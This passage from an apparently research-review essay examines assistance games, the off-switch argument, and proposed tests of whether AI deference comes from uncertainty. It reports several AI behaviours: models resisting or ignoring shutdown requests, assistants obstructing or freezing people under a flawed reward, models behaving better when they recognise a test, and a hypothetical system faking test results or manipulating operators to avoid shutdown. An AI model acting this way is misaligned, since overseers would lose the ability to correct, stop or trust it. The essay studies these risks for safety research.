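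*AssistanceZero* does not compare its method with full RLHF. The researchers explain that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent and asks raters to compare single replies. In Minecraft, more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a rater could hardly say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They add that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. These are reasonable grounds for omitting the comparison, but without it the experiment provides little evidence about the method that assistance games are supposed to replace. The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for replacing RLHF, that an assistant rewarded for the true result has no reason to deceive. The player could see every block and compare it with the plan, so the assistant had little opportunity to hide bad work.

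### The study with real players

Sixteen people each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effect of getting better at the same house. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. Neither the expert nor the AI assistants could see the plan, and none of them had seen the houses before.

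Participants rated the helpfulness of the assistance-game assistant at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, the fine-tuned one at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals were ±0.4, ±0.3 and ±0.5, so the assistance-game assistant was clearly better than the fine-tuned one and probably worse than the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with its help than alone. The study was small, and its significance test was lenient and one-sided. Still, an assistant trained entirely with a simulated player was useful to real people, which earlier work on assistance games gave little reason to expect.

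### The shortcut of rewarding the assistant's own moves

The PPO variants that reached 3.5% and 7.2% used a simplified reward that counted only the blocks the assistant placed or broke, which removed the noise from the player's moves. Without this simplification, the researchers found that the PPO assistant either wandered about or kept placing and breaking the same block. But an assistant trained on the simplified reward is no longer solving the assistance game, and the researchers warn that it may benefit from preventing the player from acting.

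Suppose a wall needs ten more blocks. Under the shared reward, the assistant receives 10 points whoever places them. Under the simplified reward, it gets 5 if it places five and 10 if it places all ten. It could earn the extra 5 by working faster, or by building a barrier between the player and the wall. Like the vacuum robot, it would also gain from the player's mistakes. If she places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared score is −1 + 1 = 0, but the assistant's own score is +1.

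The researchers report no case of an assistant obstructing the player, and one that built 3.5% of a house was probably not capable of it. Better evidence comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), in which assistants learned to help one person in a small grid world under a training objective that left out a bystander. When a box trapped the bystander in a corner, the assistant left the box there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly if the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks would have a similar reason to ignore or obstruct the player.

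The new algorithm kept the shared reward and far outperformed PPO with the shortcut, so the safer objective was not a handicap here. But developers who stay with standard methods would see the shortcut improve their results, and those results would not show the risk.

### Corrections without conflict

The most interesting behaviour for the control problem appears in a video on the *AssistanceZero* project page. The assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps her break the rest. It learned this response through training in the game, without anyone programming it. Participants in the study said they were impressed by how well the assistant learned from corrections.

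The off-switch argument relies on the same kind of inference from a person's objection. Suppose the assistant thought each block in the top row had an 80% chance of belonging there. Removing one would have an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. After the player breaks the first block, the assistant might lower the chance for the others to 10%, so removing each would have an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If eleven are left, removing them all would earn an expected 8.8 points.

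The assistant therefore gains by accepting the correction, whereas in the arguments about shutdown, the machine stands to lose by giving way. The building game has no off switch. The player can undo anything the assistant builds, but she can't pause or remove it.

The same scoring could also make the assistant override her. If she breaks a block by mistake and the assistant is still 90% sure that it belongs, putting it back is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The researchers don't report how often it did this, or whether its stated probabilities were accurate enough to justify it. Rebuilding the block is correct under the theory of assistance games, and it is probably helpful in a house with a visible plan. But it shows that learning from corrections is separate from deferring to them, and the experiment measured only the learning.

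The assistant also gave little weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point earned 50 steps later counts for about 8% of a point earned now. Even if someone could switch the assistant off, the later gains that give the critics' agent a reason to resist would matter little to it. The assistant was also less capable than the expert and always knew less about the house than the player did. The paper's impact statement cites Russell's view that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, but the experiment tested none of the conditions on which that view depends.

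The Minecraft result bears on Chan's complaint that assistance games were too hard to apply. Exact planning is infeasible in a game this size, but the experiment shows that an approximate method can produce a useful assistant when there are many possible goals. Nobody knows how close this assistant comes to the best possible one, because the best possible performance can't be calculated.

### Work since then

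The paper has had one direct imitation outside the university. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presented an open-source demonstration that uses the same setup and learns from people as they play. The company expected this approach to scale better than RLHF because nobody has to label the data. Gensyn now lists the project as no longer maintained.

In 2026, most related research moved to theory or to language models, but *MindZero* (2026) returned to building with blocks. In its simpler grid world, a person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours, and a helper tries to speed her up. Like the Minecraft assistant, the helper has to decide when to act. It saves her little work if it waits too long, but if it commits too early to the wrong colours, it has to change course, which greatly lowers its score.

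*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversations, where the assistant must decide whether to act on a request or ask what the user meant. It addresses one weakness of the Minecraft tests with simulated players, where the assistant often faced the same player it had trained with. Here the assistant plans with its own model of the user, which differs from the simulated user it talks to, so the test includes some of the error it would face with real people. Either the assistant or the user can also end the interaction, which the Minecraft player could not do. But the reward arrives only when the interaction ends, so ending it is a normal way to finish the task and seldom a veto on what the assistant wants to do.

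## What evidence would show deference that comes from uncertainty

The Minecraft assistant deferred when a player corrected it, but the player could not switch it off, so the experiment did not test the part of Russell's argument that concerns control. Finding a model that stops on request is not enough to test that part, because many models already do, and they could have several reasons. A model may treat the request as evidence of what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game. It may have learned to obey, or to agree with whoever is talking to it. It may also be copying the cooperative assistants described in its training data.

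These reasons for deferring stop applying in different circumstances, so it matters which one a system is acting on. For example, Hudson gave language models a transformed goal that made them less likely to avoid shutdown without making them less sure of their task.

### Five predictions

If an assistant defers because it is uncertain what a person wants, it should behave as follows:

1. It defers more when it is less sure what she wants, as long as her answer could change what it does.
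2. It defers more to someone with good judgement than to someone with poor judgement.
3. It defers less when asking becomes more expensive.
4. It defers even though nobody has instructed it to, or rewarded it for asking or stopping.
5. It defers less as it learns what she wants.

A merely obedient assistant would stop just as readily whatever it knew about the person interrupting it and whatever the consequences of stopping. The second prediction also rules out an assistant that only tries to please. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models trained on human ratings learn that agreement earns reward, so they may defer to a person who challenges them even when she is wrong. This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers could not look inside the models. An uncertain assistant would give less weight to challenges from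 someone who was often mistaken, whereas a sycophantic one would still defer to her.

The second prediction can also separate two kinds of learner. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its single best estimate of a person's preferences behaves the same however rational it thinks she is, because changing the assumed rationality only scales the estimate and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A robot that acts on its full posterior does behave differently as the assumed rationality changes. An assistant that ignores Alice's reliability may therefore still be learning from her, but without the probability distribution that the off-switch argument relies on.

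A robot that acts on its best estimate of what a person wants also nearly always follows that person's first order, so early obedience is weak evidence that an assistant has well-calibrated doubts.

The fourth prediction applies to training as well as prompts, because a developer who rewards a model for asking questions has in effect told it to ask. Training should therefore reward only the result. The Minecraft assistant met this condition when it learned to help a player remove extra blocks, because its reward depended only on how closely the house matched the plan.

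Critics also make the fifth prediction. An experiment showing that deference fades as an assistant learns would confirm both the mechanism Russell describes and the critics' reason for not relying on it.

An uncertain robot and an obedient one behave identically in a test where the overseer never makes mistakes and following orders has no downside. To tell them apart, researchers have to give deferring a downside or use an overseer who makes mistakes.

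### A test that keeps the average fixed

Suppose Rob can book a hotel immediately or pay to let Alice decide first. In every version of the test, the hotel is worth 10 to her on average, and only the spread of Rob's beliefs changes. The table gives the most an uncertain Rob should pay to let her decide. A negative number means he would pay to avoid letting her decide.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value to Alice | Booking without asking | Letting Alice decide | Most Rob should pay | Most he should pay if she judges correctly nine times in ten |
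|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 5.4 |

In the first row, Alice would never refuse, so letting her decide is no better than booking. The last row is the original hotel example. If the values run evenly from 10 − w to 10 + w, and w is at least 10, her decision is worth (w − 10)² / (4w). Researchers can therefore compare an assistant's behaviour with this curve, as well as check whether it defers more as its uncertainty grows.

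With a price of 3, an uncertain Rob asks in the last row and books without asking in the other two. A Rob that has learned to obey, or always to check before spending money, behaves the same in all three. Language models are inconsistent, so researchers would run each version many times and look for the price at which the model asks about half the time.

This design also tests the fifth prediction without additional rows. Read from bottom to top, the table can describe one assistant at three stages of learning, with its estimate staying at 10 while its uncertainty shrinks. The amount it will give up to defer should fall from 8 to 1.25 to 0.

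Assistants that defer for other reasons might also respond to the spread, so the test needs controls. One kind asks whenever the range of possibilities is wide. Researchers can detect it with a hotel worth between 0 and 100, a range as wide as the one in the last row. Rob should pay nothing for Alice's decision about this hotel, because she would accept every time. Another kind is unusually averse to losses. If Rob counted each loss double, booking without asking in the last row would be worth 18 − 16 = 2 to him, and he would pay up to 18 − 2 = 16 for Alice's decision. People might welcome that caution, but it goes beyond what the off-switch theorem predicts.

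Researchers also have to make sure that Rob is unsure about what Alice wants, not about the hotel. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. They found that 89.1% of the cases concerned facts about the world, such as a ticket number or an airline's rules, and 10.9% concerned what the user wanted, such as what she meant by a "later" flight. An assistant that looks up a ticket number is uncertain, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to anyone.

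Their method for telling these cases apart could also help with the test. It has a model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and predict the next action under each. If the actions differ, the missing information is about the user. If the model is still unsure of the action under every interpretation, the missing information is about the world. Before measuring how much Rob will give up, researchers could use this method to check that they had changed only his beliefs about Alice.

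A further version would test the critics' main argument by giving Rob another way to learn what Alice wants. Suppose he can read her old travel reviews for free, and they correctly predict nine times in ten whether she would like the hotel. Acting on the reviews is worth 15.4, so her decision adds only 2.6 on average instead of 8. If Rob's willingness to pay fell accordingly, it would confirm that he valued Alice's veto as information and valued it less once he had another source, which is why the critics expect a capable AI to stop deferring.

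*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. Agents based on language models have to choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. They can search documents for the date or ask the person who delegated the task, and the study varies how expensive a search is and how often the person is available. But separate policies decide when each agent searches or asks, so the study compares those policies and doesn't measure what the models would do on their own.

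### Checks for imitation

A language model may have read about the off-switch game and could then give the expected answer without being uncertain about anything. This is most likely if the prompt states the ranges as numbers, because the test then becomes an arithmetic exercise. Researchers could instead show the model Alice's past comments on similar hotels. In one version she loved some and hated others, and in another she mildly liked them all.

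Researchers could also design a test in which custom and the expected benefit of asking favor different questions. People expect an assistant to check before arranging a medical appointment but not before choosing a playlist. Suppose Alice's wishes about the appointment are obvious, while her feelings about the music are strong and hard to predict. An assistant that copies custom will ask about the appointment, while an uncertain one will ask about the playlist. In another version, researchers could tell the assistant that Alice will decide by tossing a coin. The assistant can then learn nothing about her preferences from her answer, so if it still asks, it is probably following a habit.

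*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes a prompt that researchers could adapt into such a test. A model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of human oversight, whose length is rated from 0 to 10. Another version replaces the oversight with a shutdown. Because the prompt states that the model's goal is to maximise points, the model can't learn anything about its goal from the overseer. A model that defers only to learn about its goal therefore has no reason to give up a point to avoid oversight. Researchers could compare the results with those from a version in which the overseer knows something about the goal that the model doesn't.

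Training two assistants would provide stronger evidence than testing one. Researchers could train the first in simulated assistance games, where it has to discover each user's goal, and the second on the same tasks with the goal visible and a reward for following orders. If only the first assistant paid more as the spread widened, its training on hidden goals would probably be the cause. To check that a belief about Alice produced the behaviour, as the decision level requires, they could edit that belief inside the network and see whether the payment changed by the predicted amount.

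### When assistants ask

Most of the existing evidence concerns clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduces REVOIR, a method that wraps a language model in a program much like the one that decided whether to ask Alice about a restaurant or a hotel. REVOIR also simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if it estimates that acting on the answer would be better than acting immediately, even after accounting for the time and effort the user spends reading and replying.

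One test used simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. REVOIR, given other users' preferences as examples, satisfied 59% of the preferences of users in that example group and 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that asked at every opportunity did about six points worse than REVOIR.

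REVOIR's behaviour is evidence that calculating the value of information works reasonably well when a language model supplies rough estimates. It is not evidence that a trained model would ask questions in the same way, because REVOIR's designers programmed it to use this calculation. In a second test, on ambiguous questions, the simulated user could also correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while the other methods needed more. This fits the theory, because a question is worth less when a mistake is easy to correct later. An assistant that overestimates how easily people can undo its actions will therefore ask too little.

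Replacing the value of information with a rule that reduces uncertainty for its own sake gave similar accuracy on the ambiguous questions but needed up to 2.8 times as many clarifications. An assistant can be very uncertain about something that makes no difference to what it should do, as when an action has a wide range of possible values but the person would not refuse it at any of them.

The same researchers gave ordinary reasoning models the ambiguous questions without the program. As reasoning effort rose, the models generally asked for less clarification. If the extra reasoning had resolved the ambiguities, the answers should have improved steadily, but for GPT-5.4-mini the gains were small and uneven. The researchers concluded that the models used the extra effort to compose an answer instead of considering whether they needed to ask. More reasoning did not produce the behaviour in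 the fourth prediction, at least in these models. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to tasks with different stakes, from guessing games to medical diagnosis and flight booking. Its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four domains, and its advantage was largest when questions were a heavy burden on the user. This supports the third prediction as a rule for designing assistants, though, as with REVOIR, the designers supplied the rule.

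A separate question is whether models' own doubts lead them to ask for clarification. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave three models a game in which a person describes one of three coloured grids and the model must pick it out. The game is harder when the grids are more alike. They measured each model's confidence by having it answer five times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. In another run, they told the models to ask for clarification when uncertain.

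GPT-5-mini asked a question in 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the harder ones. When it answered without asking, it got 71% of the rounds where it had asked right, compared with 91% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about a quarter of the time however hard the round was, and the smaller Qwen model almost never asked. Only 42% of the larger Qwen model's questions were relevant to the task, and when a person answered them, its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%.

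These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The GPT-5-mini result fits the first prediction, but the prompt told the model to ask when uncertain, so the study can't test the fourth. Asking also carried no penalty, and every mistake was equally bad.

Part of the difficulty may be that models express their doubts poorly. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed necessary details from half of the tasks in two sets and asked five models to score separately their confidence in their next action and how incomplete the request was. The program asked for clarification when the incompleteness score passed a threshold. On household tasks, this raised the average F1 score by 73% over a method that used a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests the agent caught with the share of its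 questions that were justified.

A model may therefore have more information about gaps in a request than its overall confidence suggests. But in the experiment a program turned that information into questions, so the results did not show whether the models would act on it without the program.

### When assistants stop

Shutdown evaluations test the behaviour that matters most for control. In a 2025 experiment, Schlatter and colleagues threatened models with shutdown partway through a series of maths problems and found that resistance depended heavily on the model and the instruction. But the task was unambiguous. A model that knows exactly which problems its user wants solved learns little about her wishes from a shutdown, so even a model built on Russell's principles might have a weak incentive to comply.

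*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns any recorded session into a shutdown test by cutting the recording off at some point, inserting a shutdown request and observing how the model responds. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of programming tasks and one set of real developers' conversations.

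The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the first set of tasks, 3.6% on the second (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on the conversations. The researchers also ran tests without signatures on Terminal-Bench 2. In another 32 tests per model, they hid a shutdown request in a file or database result that the model read while working. Stopping was the wrong response, because the request hadn't come from the operator.

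| Model | Kept working, signature available | Kept working, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

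Gemini stopped for almost everyone, which looks like obedience to the wording of the request. Anthropic's Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the signature, often kept working when it couldn't, and almost never stopped for a hidden request. Two kinds of assistant would behave like Fable 5, and the test can't distinguish them. One treats a request as evidence of its operator's wishes, so it gives little weight to requests from anyone else. The other is obedient but has been trained to ignore instructions from strangers.

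The reason for the request also made a difference. Five of the six requests ordered the model to stop. The sixth said only that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, and it had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three sets. On the developers' conversations, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. The cancellation notice is the clearest evidence that nobody wants the work any more, so an uncertain assistant would comply with it most often. But an assistant whose fixed goal was to get its changes accepted would also have no reason to continue.

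Some of the explanations models gave for carrying on, such as that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, fit neither obedience nor uncertainty. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that it was genuine, which left no doubt about who was asking. The stated reasons suggest that these models gave more weight to finishing than to what the request implied, although what a model writes may not be its real reason.

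Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The programming tasks averaged 0.92 and 0.97 even before the shutdown request. The developers' conversations averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after, close to the 0.81 that the judges gave to a separate set of real transcripts. Building tests from real conversations therefore helps, although outside judges can't establish what the tested model recognised.

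The equal-average test is less vulnerable to this problem than a single shutdown request. If every version looks equally like a test, a model that recognises this might be more obedient in all of them, but that would not explain a difference between versions. To fake the result, a model would have to work out which pattern the researchers were looking for.

Neither shutdown evaluation varied how unsure the model was about what its user wanted. Schlatter and colleagues varied the instruction, and Biyani and colleagues varied the model, the task, the wording, the timing and the model's ability to verify who was asking. The clarification studies varied the ambiguity of the request, but their models had no shutdown to accept or refuse.

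Researchers could combine the two approaches. They could take a recorded session and make two copies, one in which the developer explains exactly what she wants and one in which she is vague, then insert the same shutdown request in both. A model that defers because it is uncertain should be more willing to stop in the vague version, while an obedient one should respond the same way in both. Stopping would need to have some downside, because otherwise the model would readily stop in both versions.

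### Failures of systems built in other ways

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Failures like this are evidence that developers need a better way to keep capable systems under control. But the model's behaviour, good or bad, can't be evidence for or against using uncertain objectives, because OpenAI did not train it as a player in an assistance game.

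Such failures could still help researchers judge whether the method is relevant. If a model oversteps its authority because it wrongly assumes that its user would approve, better-calibrated doubt about her wishes should make it ask first. If it knows that she would object and acts anyway, more doubt wouldn't help. Before a model acts, researchers could ask it whether its user would approve, or look for that belief inside the network, then see how often it oversteps when it expects approval and when it expects an objection.

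### What each side would have to accept

The disagreement covers several claims, and the same result could strengthen arguments on both sides.

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained only on results pays for Alice's decision when the spread is wide, but not when it is narrow | Training can produce an assistant that weighs her possible wishes, which Shah doubts developers can ensure | Whether it still does so in unfamiliar situations |
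| The same network stops paying at the point the arithmetic predicts | Both the off-switch argument and the argument that deference ends | How soon a more capable system would reach that point |
| An assistant that could learn in secret asks to continue learning, and accepts a refusal | Russell's reply to Yudkowsky | Whether it would accept once it trusted its own learning more than people's judgement |
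| An assistant stops deferring when it finds a cheaper source of information | The Arbital argument | Whether people could block the other sources |
| An assistant accepts correction when none of its hypotheses describes what Alice wants | The hope that people can repair mistakes in time | Why it accepted, since uncertainty among wrong hypotheses does not predict this |

Experiments are less likely to change Yudkowsky's mind than Shah's. Yudkowsky's claim is about where a learning rule ends up after the AI has taken in all the useful evidence. An experiment that lasts a few hours can't reach that point, so a fully specified assistance game would be better evidence against this claim. Shah's doubts are about what training produces, so the comparison of two trained assistants is relevant to them, especially with evidence from inside the networks.

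Russell's case rests on theorems that hold under certain assumptions, and experiments can test whether those assumptions describe a real assistant and real people. The middle reading of "solve" should be the easiest to settle with evidence. Its defenders need to show that a system keeps deferring for longer than its overseers take to notice an error. Researchers could plant a known mistake in the system's model of people, then measure how long the system defers and how long the overseers take to notice. If the system usually became too confident to accept correction before anyone noticed, defenders would have to give up the middle reading for systems of that kind.

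### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Current assistants usually know less about a user's wishes than she does, so in most tests she is the better judge. The critics are worried about cases where the assistant is the better judge. Researchers can get closer to those cases without building a superhuman system by giving the overseer less time or information, or by replacing her with a weaker model.

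The table's last row gives a prediction for this experiment. If Alice judges correctly with probability q, her decision is worth 26q − 18 more than booking without asking. That is 5.4 at 90% accuracy, 2.8 at 80%, and zero at about 69%. If real assistants followed this formula as Alice's accuracy fell, researchers would have some reason to expect it to hold for assistants more capable than any available now. But that would favour the critics, because under the formula an assistant stops asking once people's judgement is poor enough compared with its own.

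A weak system may also accept shutdown because it can't prevent it. Researchers can test for this by giving the system an easy and reliable way to avoid shutdown in a simulated environment. The system would then face the same choice as a more powerful one, provided it believed the simulation was real. More capable systems will probably be better at telling the difference.

Other abilities are harder to test in staged scenarios. Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests measure only a model's behavior after a shutdown request arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would appear fully compliant. They also test only goals that appear in the conversation, such as fixing a bug, and not goals a model might have acquired in training. Both gaps matter more as systems become better at planning.

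Bad results on weaker systems are also ambiguous, because a model that doesn't act on its uncertainty may be failing at a calculation that a better model would get right. GPT-5-mini used questions more sensibly than the Qwen models, which suggests that some failures will disappear as models improve. However, the reasoning models in the REVOIR study produced fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, so developers can't assume that greater ability alone will fix the problem.

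A system with a different goal could also learn to produce the right answers. If it understood the theory well enough to work out how much an uncertain assistant would give up to get Alice's decision, it could give up exactly that much in every test while it was still weak enough for people to stop it. This would be easier for a more capable system, so a perfect match with the predicted amounts would be weaker evidence of that system's motives.
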